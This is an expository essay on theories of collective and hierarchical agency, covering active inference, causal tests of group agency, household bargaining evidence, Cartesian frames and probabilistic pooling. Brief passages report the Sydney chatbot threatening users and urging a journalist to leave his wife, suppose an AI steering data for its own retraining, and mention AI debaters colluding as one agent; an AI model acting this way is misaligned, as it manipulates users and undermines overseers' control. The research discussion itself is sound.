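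A firm can be misled about its own members, much as a person in the rubber-hand illusion is misled about their own body. If a manager makes employees sign their names on a loyalty survey, nearly all of them will report that they are loyal. This removes the prediction error without making anyone more loyal. A theorist would therefore have to specify whether the firm's fixed belief is about what employees actually want or about the reports that reach the manager. Kulveit might welcome the example as a description of real firms, because active inference predicts that people will partly confuse what they hope for with what they expect, but the example still makes "the firm wants loyalty" harder to define.

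Kulveit is fairly cautious about the theory, comparing it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists had many competing formulations and didn't know which were equivalent. Some supporters of the theory now apply it to all living things, which Kulveit thinks may be too ambitious. Kulveit says only that this kind of mathematics seems a more promising starting point for hierarchical agency than the alternatives.

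### Goals in conflict

Ngo also admires active inference but doubts that it can describe conflict between an agent's own goals. Economists can model two utility maximisers who threaten or bargain with each other, but as far as Ngo knows, nobody can yet do the same for two goals inside one active inference agent. The theory treats the parts of an agent as cooperating, while whole agents may compete. A scale-free theory can't treat one layer differently from the others in this way.

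The problem appears when the parts combine their predictions. The standard method is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Suppose a firm's sales department predicts that the factory will make 100 bicycles a week and its production department predicts 60. In active inference, these predictions also guide what the factory does. If sales has a weight of 1 and production a weight of 3, the result is (100 + 3 × 60) / 4 = 70. If sales pretends to be as confident as production, the result rises to 80. Sales could also raise it to 80 by keeping its original weight and predicting 140. Either way, sales gains by misreporting, so the method is not incentive-compatible.

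Ngo would replace the averaging with markets, auctions and votes. Kulveit thinks markets allow too narrow a range of interactions and has worked on a different extension. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Kulveit co-wrote, models games between agents that minimise free energy. Here, free energy measures how far an agent's beliefs about the future diverge from its preferences, which take the form of a biased prediction. The agents can differ in how rational they are, and some can have mistaken models of the world.

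Hyland and colleagues compare what happens when each agent minimises its own free energy with what happens when the agents minimise it jointly. This helps with Ngo's concern because it brings strategy into active inference, but it only deals with agents on the same layer. The two supermarkets could be the agents, and the comparison would show what they lose by acting separately, but it wouldn't describe a supermarket that wants its own cashiers to have different preferences.

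*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which a collection of active inference agents behaves like one larger active inference agent. There must be a boundary between the collection and its surroundings, each agent's own inference must run faster than the influence between agents, and the whole must settle into a steady state. An established firm might roughly satisfy these conditions, but a cult that is converting recruits, the case Kulveit most wants to describe, is much less likely to be in a steady state.

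Simulations and simple physical models also suggest that agency at one layer doesn't guarantee agency at the next. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated games between active inference agents and found that the group as a whole didn't necessarily minimise expected free energy, the quantity that guides such an agent's choice of actions. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) studies a spin glass, a physicist's model of many interacting magnets. If each magnet is a specially designed active inference agent, their combined behaviour also amounts to a form of inference. But the result is "very fragile", and simple changes to the agents or their interactions destroy it.

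*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish as having a belief about where the water gets darker, and proposes that the school forms this belief through the fish's movements. Unlike in many earlier models of swarms, the individuals don't each need a smaller copy of the group's model. This could help explain how a group can know things that its members don't. However, the school's belief is about the water, and a cult also needs beliefs and goals about its members.

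### AI systems with conflicting aims

Kulveit's interest in this comes partly from how developers train AI systems. He suggests thinking of a chatbot trained to be helpful and to avoid causing harm as a system with smaller agents inside it, one tracking each aim. If the system helps prepare the data for its own further training, it could strengthen some of these agents and weaken others. The system would then have something like preferences about its members.

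One of Kulveit's examples is Sydney, the code name of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users and told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute most people's view that this was a blatant failure, but points out that Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging and that the journalist may have wanted the dramatic interview he got. Kulveit concludes that when an AI system receives conflicting aims and no rule for resolving them, almost anything it does will be aligned with somebody's wishes.

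This is a good argument for having such a rule, but much weaker evidence that Sydney contained several agents. If we can find a wish to fit every possible response, the wishes don't help us predict anything, as with Dennett's lectern.

### Objections to the project

A reader of the dialogue argued that even a human mind is modelled "very poorly" as a group of agents. The reader added that the idea is not very useful and is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. An AI system may likewise have components with different abilities and tendencies, none of which is much like an agent. Kulveit expects the first AI systems with general human-level intelligence to be composite in much the same way as a human mind, but offered little evidence that either is composite.

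In another exchange, below the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement, a commenter observed that a three-layer neural network can be described as one agent or as three agents passing messages, and that it trains identically either way. Kulveit replied that a part is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance describes it well, so the boundaries between agents are fluid. That reply is consistent, but it means that somebody has to show in each case that describing the parts as agents improves the predictions. This is easy for firms and cults, because their members are people. Kulveit's project would still be worthwhile if it worked only for groups of people, but it would be less useful for understanding a single AI system.

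Critics also doubt that one theory can cover so much. In economics, politics and psychology, researchers use mathematics for parts of a system and combine several kinds of tools to understand the whole. Kulveit's critic thought AI safety researchers were too attached to formal methods. Another reader cited physics to warn that the rules can change completely between small and large scales. A critic of Ngo's version pointed out that evolution gives individuals a special status, because the parts of one animal survive or die together, while the members of a community can prosper at one another's expense.

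The last two objections are strong against a theory in which every layer behaves alike, but weaker against Kulveit's requirement that every layer be the same type of object. Game theorists describe both a shopper and a superpower as players with options and payoffs, without implying that the two behave alike.

Kulveit replied to the worry about formal methods that an exact theory would be valuable for specifying how an AI system's values should be allowed to change. For example, a developer who wants a model to get better at predicting text can train it to minimise an exact measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Alternatively, the developer can reward the model for following the instruction to make what it reads "less surprising", with another model judging the results. Kulveit expects the second method to go wrong under heavy training, because the judge's interpretation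 of "surprising" is probably not very stable. The same could happen with words like "kind" or "loyal". This is a fair reason to want a formula, although a stable formula could still measure the wrong thing.

Kulveit isn't sure that "hierarchical agency" is the right name, and Ngo dislikes "hierarchical" because a theory can be hierarchical without being scale-free. For example, an account of an army in which generals set aims, officers make plans and soldiers carry them out has three layers, but it describes each layer differently. Ngo prefers "coalitional" because coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as a group of allied countries divides into countries and then provinces. Ngo is right about "hierarchical", which also wrongly suggests that the upper layer gives the orders. But "coalitional" suggests that members joined with their own aims and still bargain over them, and a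 cult's members may no longer have such aims.

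## When does a group count as one agent?

One can describe a family, a firm or a school of fish either as one agent or as several. Kulveit judges each description by how well it predicts, but that leaves open how to compare the predictions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose an exact test. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model, in which one rational decision-maker replaces several members, correctly predicts what the group does. The model must also predict what the group would do if circumstances changed, because almost any record of past behaviour fits some goal.

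The test doesn't depend on how the group works internally. Members needn't have a leader, share intentions or even want the same things, so an improvising jazz ensemble could pass. The test is therefore much less demanding than theories that require members to think of themselves as acting together.

### Comparing two models

A causal model is a list of variables with a description of how each depends on the others. It can be used to predict the effects of interventions, such as how many strawberries a greengrocer would sell if the council capped the price. In a causal game, agents choose the values of some of the variables, and each agent has a policy for doing so. The greengrocer's policy might be to halve the price of strawberries at five o'clock. If her customers began to wait until five, she would change the policy. Jørgensen and colleagues use models that can represent this change,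 because the models include variables for how each part of the system works as well as for what happens on a given day.

Suppose a detailed model covers every citizen of a country and a simple one treats the country as a single agent. Two translations connect them. One turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example by replacing a thousand votes with the policy that won. The other turns interventions on the citizens into interventions on the country, so that a campaign that makes 300 people less keen on driving becomes a change in how much the country values cheap petrol. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if translating before the intervention gives the same answer as translating after it:

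translation of (the outcome of intervention *y* in the detailed model) = the outcome of (the translation of *y*) in the simple model

This must hold for every intervention the translation covers, and when nobody intervenes. The country is then a collective agent if, in the simple model, its policy is always a rational response to everything else, given some utility function. "Rational" usually means no other policy would give a higher expected utility.

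### Goals that allow everything

Any object can pass the rationality part of this test. If Dennett's lectern is assigned a utility of 5 whatever happens, every policy has the same expected utility, so anything the lectern does is a best response and no behaviour could prove the description wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model. The lectern fails this condition. So does a simple thermostat, although it meets List's conditions for agency. If an electrician wires the heating so that switching it on cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, whereas a person who noticed the problem would leave it off.

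The definition excludes things that never adapt, but it still admits some things that are given a constant utility function. For example, a weathervane might rust in a wet climate and stop following the wind. Its policy depends on the climate, and a constant utility function makes every policy equally rational, so the weathervane counts as a non-trivial agent. To exclude it, the definition would also have to require that the utility function rule out some of the ways the policy could have changed.

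### A robot with two parts

The paper's main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a common design called actor-critic, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so neither part has the actual reward as its goal.

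Suppose a delivery robot of this kind can take the main road or a side road, and its reward is a tip. It arrives on time with probability 0.2 by the main road and 0.7 by the side road. Customers tip with probability 0.9 if it is on time and 0.1 if it is late. An accurate critic predicts:

- **Main road:** 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- **Side road:** 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The robot behaves as if it wanted tips. The actor takes the side road, but if roadworks cut the chance of arriving on time that way to 0.1, the critic's prediction for the side road falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the actor switches to the main road.

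A standard method for inferring an agent's incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to affect whether the parcel arrives on time. Earlier researchers had proposed treating the pair as one agent that maximises the reward, but hadn't shown why this was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction. The single agent chooses the same road as the pair, whatever the chances of punctuality and tips.

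However, the one-agent model has no variable for the critic. If a prankster makes the critic predict 0.9 for the main road, the robot will take that road and lose tips. This doesn't count against the abstraction, because the translation doesn't cover interventions on the critic. The pair counts as one agent when the roads or customers change, but not when someone tampers with the critic. Similarly, a firm may act like a single profit-maximiser when the price of steel rises, but not when a supplier bribes its purchasing manager. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends on which changes we want to predict.

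### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. It concerns what they call a strong abstraction, in which some intervention on the detailed model corresponds to every possible setting of the simple one. Suppose that:

1. No two different inputs to the group's decision become the same input in the simple model.
2. Every part of the detailed model that makes up the decision has a fixed policy, which doesn't respond to changes elsewhere.

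Then the group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model. For example, ten thermostats in an office block won't correct for the electrician's mistake any more than one would. None of their policies changes, so their combined response to a cold morning doesn't change either.

The condition on inputs is necessary because a coarse description of the inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a kiosk always sells umbrellas in rain and gloves in snow. If a model classes both as "bad weather" and winters turn from rainy to snowy, the kiosk will seem to have changed its policy for bad weather.

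The result has little bearing on firms or states, because people adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results can help with AI safety, since several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. In one proposed safety method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. The method could fail if the debaters acted as one agent, but the theorem can't rule this out for debaters that adapted to each other in training.

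A group whose members adapt and all want the same thing is not necessarily an agent. Suppose two friends without phones lose each other in town. Each gets a utility of 1 if they meet at the café, 2 if they meet at the restaurant, and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other to go to the café, neither can do better by going to the restaurant alone, so both may end up at the café. A single agent in charge of both would always send them to the restaurant. The one-agent model therefore makes a wrong prediction, and the friends fail the test.

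They would pass if each chose assuming that the other would adapt to the choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Each would then go to the restaurant. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason as well as what they want. Likewise, a cult that has given all its members the same goal still needs a way to coordinate them before it acts as one agent.

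### Matching pennies

A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue with Claude suggested another model, in which a particular choice shows intent if, for some beliefs and some utility function, it is the only option with the highest expected utility. The word "only" excludes constant utility functions, under which all options tie.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each can also toss the coin and show whatever comes up. Suppose both toss. The first player's choice to toss shows intent if she believes that her opponent will anticipate any definite choice, showing tails if she picks heads and heads if she picks tails. She would then be certain to lose by picking either side, while tossing gives her an even chance. The second player's choice to toss shows intent for the same kind of reason.

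We can also treat the pair as one agent that chooses for both players. Two tosses produce each of the four combinations with probability ¼, so the expected utility of tossing is the average of the four utilities. That average can't be higher than the utility of the best combination, which the pair could have chosen for certain. No utility function therefore makes two tosses the pair's only best option, so the pair shows no intent, although both players do.

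If both players choose heads, the pair shows intent, for example with a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else. But so would two strangers in different cities who happened to put coins on their tables heads up. The reviewer called the model "extremely simplistic", and it needs something like the causal test's interventions. For example, if somebody offered the strangers a prize for showing two tails but told only one of them, the other would have no reason to turn a coin over.

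### Countries that vote on pollution

Groups may also behave almost, but not exactly, like single agents. To measure this, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

U = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total from all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

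The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to predict changes in countries' preferences from changes in citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones. A baseline always predicted the level of pollution the countries would choose without intervention. The errors below are summed across the five countries and averaged over the interventions.

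| Voting method | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, citizens report their utility functions, and payments make honesty their best strategy. The country then picks the level with the highest total utility. Adding up functions of the form above gives another function of that form, so each country is a single agent whose utility is Harsanyi's equally weighted sum. The small remaining error comes from training the network. There is no such proof for the median vote, but the one-agent model still predicts it well.

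The poor result for the random dictator doesn't show that those countries lack goals. Once a country has drawn its dictator, it acts exactly as one agent would, because it follows one citizen's utility function. The model failed because it had no information about which citizen had been drawn. This is common in politics, where a government may be hard to predict before an election and easy to predict afterwards.

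The good result for the median vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the simple model, country *c* pollutes

*q*_c = α_c/2 − δ_c*Q*

where α_c measures how much the country gains from pollution and δ_c how strongly it reacts to the world total, both relative to its local costs. The network can set α_c freely after each intervention. Suppose there are two countries and δ is 0.1 for both. If they pollute 3 and 5, α values of 7.6 and 11.6 fit perfectly. If they pollute 0 and 20, values of 4 and 44 fit just as well. For any pollution levels there are preferences that would explain them, so the low error mainly shows that a network can learn how citizens' preferences affect pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. In a stricter test, one would estimate a country's preferences from some of its choices and use them, unchanged, to predict others.

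### Who receives the money

Economists have run something close to this stricter test on families. If a household is one agent with a fixed utility function, it spends its total income in whatever way it likes best, so moving 10 pounds a week from the husband's income to the wife's doesn't change what the family buys. Economists call this income pooling. A household that maximised a sum of its members' utilities with fixed weights would also pool its income.

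In the late 1970s, the United Kingdom replaced a child tax credit that had mostly gone to fathers with a cash payment to mothers. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) used this reform to test whether couples pool their income. After the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's, which the one-agent model doesn't predict. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in fashion probably doesn't explain the result. But the reform changed the form of the payment as well as the recipient, and parents might treat a visible cash payment for children differently from a slightly lower tax bill, whoever receives it.

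A larger example comes from South Africa, where the government raised black people's state pensions towards the level of white people's at the end of apartheid. By 1993, women could claim from the age of 60 and men from 65. Most recipients got 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. More than a quarter of black children under five lived with a pensioner.

In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, Duflo (2003) compared children living with someone just old enough for the pension with children living with someone slightly too young. She estimated that a woman's pension raised girls' weight for their height by 1.19 standard deviations, which would move an average girl above about 88% of the reference population. A man's pension had no detectable effect on girls, and neither pension had a significant effect on boys. The benefit to girls appeared mainly when the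 pensioner was their mother's mother.

Families with a woman over 60 may differ from families with a slightly younger woman, so Duflo also looked at height, which reflects nutrition since birth. Children born after the expansion had benefited for their whole lives, and older children for only part of theirs. If the pension helped, the younger children in families with a pensioner should have been taller, relative to other children their age, than the older ones. Girls in families where a woman received the pension showed this pattern, with a difference of 1.16 standard deviations.

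The evidence that women's pensions helped girls is stronger than the evidence that men's pensions didn't. The estimate for men's pensions is −0.10 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.74, so its 95% confidence interval includes an effect as large as the women's. When Duflo directly compared the effects on girls of having an eligible woman and an eligible man in the household, the *p*-value was 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The working paper, *Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (Duflo, 2000), concluded that the household doesn't function as a unitary entity. The published abstract says only that the efficiency of such programmes may depend on the recipient's gender. A later South African study, *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation*, supports a bargaining explanation. It found that pensions gave women more power over household decisions, which reduced child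 deprivation.

The two countries' results are fairly good evidence against a household with one fixed utility function, and they fit the view of a group as a coalition. A wife with her own income can get more of what she wants, perhaps because she could manage better without an agreement. But the household may still act as one agent at any given time. Husband and wife might agree on an efficient deal each year, which amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with a larger weight for whoever has more income. In the causal test, paying the mother instead of the father would then translate into a change in the household's preferences. A supermarket can therefore treat the family as one shopper when it predicts the effect of cheaper milk, but a government designing a child benefit can't, because its choice of which parent to pay may change those preferences.

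### Three accounts of a crisis

States are the most familiar composite agents in politics. The political scientist Graham Allison gave a classic account of how far a state can be described as one agent in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in three ways.

The rational actor model treats each state as one agent. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so it put shorter-range ones in Cuba. The United States wanted them removed without a war, so it chose a naval blockade over an air strike.

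The organisational model treats a state's behaviour as the output of large organisations that follow routines. This explains behaviour that would be puzzling from a single rational agent. For example, the Soviet government wanted to keep the missiles secret until they were ready, but its crews didn't camouflage the sites, and American spy planes photographed them. The crews were following the routine they used at home, where nobody camouflaged the sites. Like the thermostats, they applied a fixed policy in a setting where it no longer worked.

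The governmental politics model treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials who differ in their interests and influence. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to attack Cuba, and the blockade emerged from days of argument. This model is close to the view of a group as a coalition.

The models are mostly useful for different questions. The Soviet Union's aims are a starting point for explaining why it sent missiles to Cuba, but explaining why the missiles were so easy to find requires knowing about the crews. However, Allison fitted all three models to a crisis whose outcome he already knew. Each can explain a great deal in hindsight, so the case is better evidence of what the one-agent model leaves out than of which model predicts best. To test their predictions, analysts would have to write down each model's forecasts before a series of crises and compare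 them with what happened.

### Colonies and packs

If a harvester ant colony's food moves, its foragers soon find the new place, and if something blocks their path, they find another route. Yet each ant follows simple rules, such as laying a chemical trail when carrying food. If those rules never change, the colony may be more like the office thermostats than the greengrocer, because it responds to where the food is but may not change how it responds. However, natural selection can change the rules over many generations, so one can ask whether selection shapes the colony as if it were one agent with a goal.

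Biologists often treat an animal as if it were trying to leave as many copies of its genes as possible. In *Capturing the Superorganism* (2009), Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen concluded that a group can be treated the same way only if there is no selection within it, meaning that no member's genes can spread at the expense of other members' genes. This happens if all the members are clones, or if something completely suppresses competition between them.

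Suppose a group of ten animals raises 100 young if everyone cooperates. If five of them cheat by feeding only their own young, the group raises 80, of which 60 belong to the cheats. The group has done worse, but the cheats' share has grown from half to three quarters, so cheating can spread. Someone who assumed the group was maximising its number of young would make the wrong prediction. If the ten were clones, a gene for cheating would gain nothing at the others' expense, because they would all carry it.

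Honeybees are not clones, but they come close to the other condition. Workers can lay eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat nearly all of them. Lions are far from meeting either condition. When new males take over a pride, they often kill their predecessors' cubs. This makes little sense as an action by the pride, but the males' own reproductive interests easily explain it.

These conditions are very strict and apply to one particular goal. A wolf pack with some internal competition can still hunt as a unit, and treating it as one agent may predict the hunt well. The theory doesn't carry over directly to firms, whose members mostly pursue things other than descendants. But a firm could measure one factor from the theory: how much its members can gain at one another's expense. If salespeople earn bonuses for taking customers from their colleagues, the firm is likely to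 act less like one agent.

### Ten guesses that must add up

Experiments on groups of AI systems allow more control, because a researcher can run the same group hundreds of times and change one instruction. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

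If the target is 63 and all ten agents say 6, the total is 60. If they then all say 7, it is 70. Agents that reason alike can alternate between these guesses forever, because ten identical guesses never add up to 63. They succeed only if some change their guess while others keep theirs, for example if three say 7 and seven say 6. Human groups can reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

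Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl tested whether the groups were more than collections of individuals by measuring synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses carry together but none carries alone. For instance, you can't tell whether two coins match by looking at only one. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions. Personas made the agents differ more consistently from one another, and the instruction to think about others strengthened this effect. The guesses of three agents in one round helped to predict the whole group's error in the next only when the agents had that instruction. Even then,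 three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the groups seem to have coordinated by responding to the shared feedback rather than through more complex patterns.

One of Riedl's tests is less convincing than its combined result suggests. Combining the *p*-values from all the groups gave overwhelming evidence for synergy, but only about 3.5% of individual groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, and chance alone would give about 5%. Other tests in the paper, with corrections for bias, also point to synergy, but it is hard to say that any particular group had it.

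The instruction that produced the most coordinated groups didn't reliably make them win, and all three conditions had about the same success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy, meaning information that the agents have in common, predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as a balance between working towards the same goal and taking different roles. That seems plausible, since ten agents who all move together overshoot and ten who ignore the feedback make no progress, but the evidence comes from one game.

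Synergy is not the same as agency. Riedl points out that it occurs in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. The causal test would check more directly whether a group acts as one agent. A single player who heard "too low" at 60 and "too high" at 70 would try a number in between. If a group does the same, and does so again when the experimenter changes the target, then treating it as one player predicts its behaviour. If it keeps alternating between 60 and 70, it doesn't act as one agent, however much synergy its guesses contain.

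### Testing the four views against one another

Most of this evidence tests whether a group acts as one agent or many, so it can't fully distinguish the four views of what a composite agent is. For example, evidence against income pooling counts against treating a family's preferences as a sum of its members' preferences with fixed weights, but a family whose members bargain may also want its children to be honest. Researchers would need interventions for which the four views predict different results.

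Take a cooperative of ten fishing-boat owners that must decide whether to close its fishing ground for a season. In its simplest form, each view makes a different set of predictions:

| Intervention | Sum with fixed weights | Own judgments | Coalition | Goals about members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner gets a good offer from another port, but wants the same decision as before | No change | No change | Decision moves towards her wishes | Cooperative tries to make her more attached to it |
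| New owners replace the old ones and want the same decision, but for different reasons | No change | Decision may change | No change | No change, unless it cares about their reasons |
| Owners stop caring about the cooperative, but work as well as before | Decisions follow their new wishes | Earlier commitments still guide decisions | Owners renegotiate | Cooperative tries to make them care again |

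The second row assumes that the cooperative votes on its reasons and derives its decision from them, as the premise-based court did. The third row requires that the owners work just as well as before, because otherwise the cooperative might promote loyalty only to catch more fish. If the cooperative spends money on restoring their loyalty even when this doesn't affect the catch, it probably wants loyalty for some other reason.

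None of the studies above made an intervention like the one in the third row. Jørgensen and colleagues changed what their simulated citizens wanted, but the simulated countries could respond only by changing how much they polluted. A real government whose citizens lost interest in driving might advertise cars to protect its carmakers. To represent this, the detailed model would need an arrow from the government's decisions back to the citizens' preferences.

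Even then, an attempt to change members' minds could have more than one explanation. Three owners who want the ground to stay open might pay for a loyalty campaign because they expect loyal members to vote with them, which would make the campaign part of the bargaining. Researchers could check by replacing those three owners. If the campaign stops, it was probably theirs. If their successors continue it despite gaining nothing themselves, the goal is easier to ascribe to the cooperative.

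## Can a group and its members be the same kind of mathematical object?

A theorist needs one mathematical object for the fishing cooperative and another for each owner to write down that the cooperative wants loyal owners. Kulveit wants these objects to be of the same type. Harsanyi's weighted sum achieves this only for goals. Two newer formalisms use a single type of object for the whole agent. One represents an agent by what it can do, and the other by the probabilities of the outcomes it expects and favours.

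### Agents as tables of acts

Decision theorists often draw a choice as a table, with a row for each act the agent could take, a column for each way the world could be, and an outcome in each cell. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) builds a general theory on such tables. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts *A*, a set of environments *E*, and a rule that assigns a possible world *a* · *e* to each pair of an act *a* and an environment *e*. "Cartesian" refers to the sharp division between the agent, which freely chooses the row, and everything else, which determines the column.

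Suppose Lena and Omar share a rowing boat and have one oar each, on opposite sides. If we treat the boat and its crew as one agent, its frame is:

| Boat's act | Calm water | Strong current |
|---|---|---|
| Both row | reaches island | stays put |
| Only Lena rows | goes in circles | drifts |
| Only Omar rows | goes in circles | drifts |
| Neither rows | stays put | drifts |

The two middle rows are identical, so at this level of description they are the same act. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they match after such duplicates are removed. The rows would differ in a finer description that recorded whether the boat circles left or right. The theory has rules for moving between coarser and finer descriptions.

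Lena's own frame has only two acts, and Omar is now part of her environment:

| Lena's act | Omar rows, calm | Omar rests, calm | Omar rows, current | Omar rests, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | reaches island | goes in circles | stays put | drifts |
| Rest | goes in circles | stays put | drifts | drifts |

Let *X* be Lena's acts, *Y* Omar's acts and *Z* the states of the water, and let *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) be the world that results. The boat's frame has acts *X* × *Y* and environment *Z*, while Lena's has acts *X* and environment *Y* × *Z*. Both frames use the same *f* and differ only in whether Omar's acts belong to the agent or the environment.

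The general definition of a subagent uses a third table. Its rows are Lena's acts, its columns are Omar's, and each cell contains an act of the boat. If Lena rows and Omar rests, the cell contains "only Lena rows". We then look up that act in the boat's frame to find the resulting world. Lena is a subagent of the boat because this procedure reproduces her frame. More generally, frame *C* is a subagent of frame *D* if some table of *D*'s acts turns *D* into a frame equivalent to *C*.

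This definition also covers an agent that gives up some of its options. If Lena and Omar promise to row together or not at all, the boat has two acts instead of four, and the restricted boat counts as a subagent of the original. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent arises in two steps. First the group gives up some or none of its acts, and then one member takes control of part of the remaining choice.

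The definition treats every layer the same way. If a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department, and the department is a subagent of the corporation, then the assistant is a subagent of the corporation. A group can also have acts that no member has, such as "both row", which neither Lena nor Omar can choose. In Arrow's theorem, by contrast, the members and the group all rank the same options. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* (Burgess, 2018) takes a related approach, describing agents by the promises they make and using scaling rules to replace sets of agents with "super-agents".

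### A table without goals

Kulveit told Filan that a problem with Cartesian frames is that their objects don't have goals or desires. The theory as it stands therefore has no way to express "the cult wants its members to be more cultish."

Suppose the recruit can study medicine, hand out leaflets or go home. If the cult locks the door, she loses two of these acts. A frame represents this change well, and her restricted frame is a subagent of her old one, just as the boat with the promise was a subagent of the boat without it. If the cult instead leaves the door open and persuades her that medicine is worthless, her frame doesn't change, because she still has all three acts and they still lead to the same worlds.

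The theory also lets us swap a frame's rows and columns. If we do this to the boat's frame, the water becomes an agent that chooses between calm and current, and the rowers become its environment. The result is still a valid frame, although ascribing goals to the water would not help us predict anything. A frame describes a position from which something could act, whether or not anything with beliefs and goals occupies it.

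Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They would like to add probabilities over environments, so that the theory can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, and they expect utilities to be easier to add. The cells can already contain numbers. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between a seaside road, worth 1, 5 or 7 to her depending on the weather, and a highway, always worth 5.

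Putting numbers in the cells isn't enough to answer Kulveit, however. A subagent's frame must use the same set of worlds as the group's. If the cells contained only the boat's utilities, Lena's frame would contain them too, and she could never disagree with the boat. We could put two numbers in each cell, such as 3 for the boat and 1 for Lena if they reach the island. Lena and the boat could then want different things, but the boat still couldn't want Lena to care more about the island, because no act changes the number she attaches to a given world. Kulveit once hoped someone would develop frames into a theory that could express such wants, but it seems nobody has.

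### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo's paper with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, gives agents goals from the start. It first appeared in 2025, and a machine-learning conference published it in 2026. The paper defines an agent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. As in active inference, the agent favours the outcomes it predicts. For instance, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

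An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a welfare of about −0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.605. The choice of the logarithm comes from machine learning, where developers train most neural networks to give the training data as high a log probability as possible.

The group's distribution comes from logarithmic pooling. For each outcome *o*, we raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale:

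P(*o*) = P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × … / *Z*

The weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, and *Z* makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. The formula is closely related to Harsanyi's sum, because it takes a weighted sum of the members' log probabilities and turns the total back into probabilities. The group is a distribution like any of its members, so it can join a larger group.

The obvious alternative to logarithmic pooling is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. This gives the same result as the random dictator, where a member chosen at random decides. A member who strongly dislikes an outcome, and so gives it almost no chance, can nearly veto it under logarithmic pooling, but under linear pooling the others can still make it likely.

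Consider two flatmates, Nina and Sam, who spend their evenings together. Both mostly like to stay in. Nina also has some interest in the cinema, and Sam in football. With equal weights, the two rules give:

| | Stay in | Cinema | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sam | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

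For the logarithmic pool, we multiply the two probabilities in each column and take the square root, which gives 0.9, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.96, gives the figures in the table.

If evenings follow Nina's own distribution, her expected score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.358

If they follow the logarithmic pool, it is

0.9375 ln 0.9 + 0.03125 ln 0.09 + 0.03125 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.318

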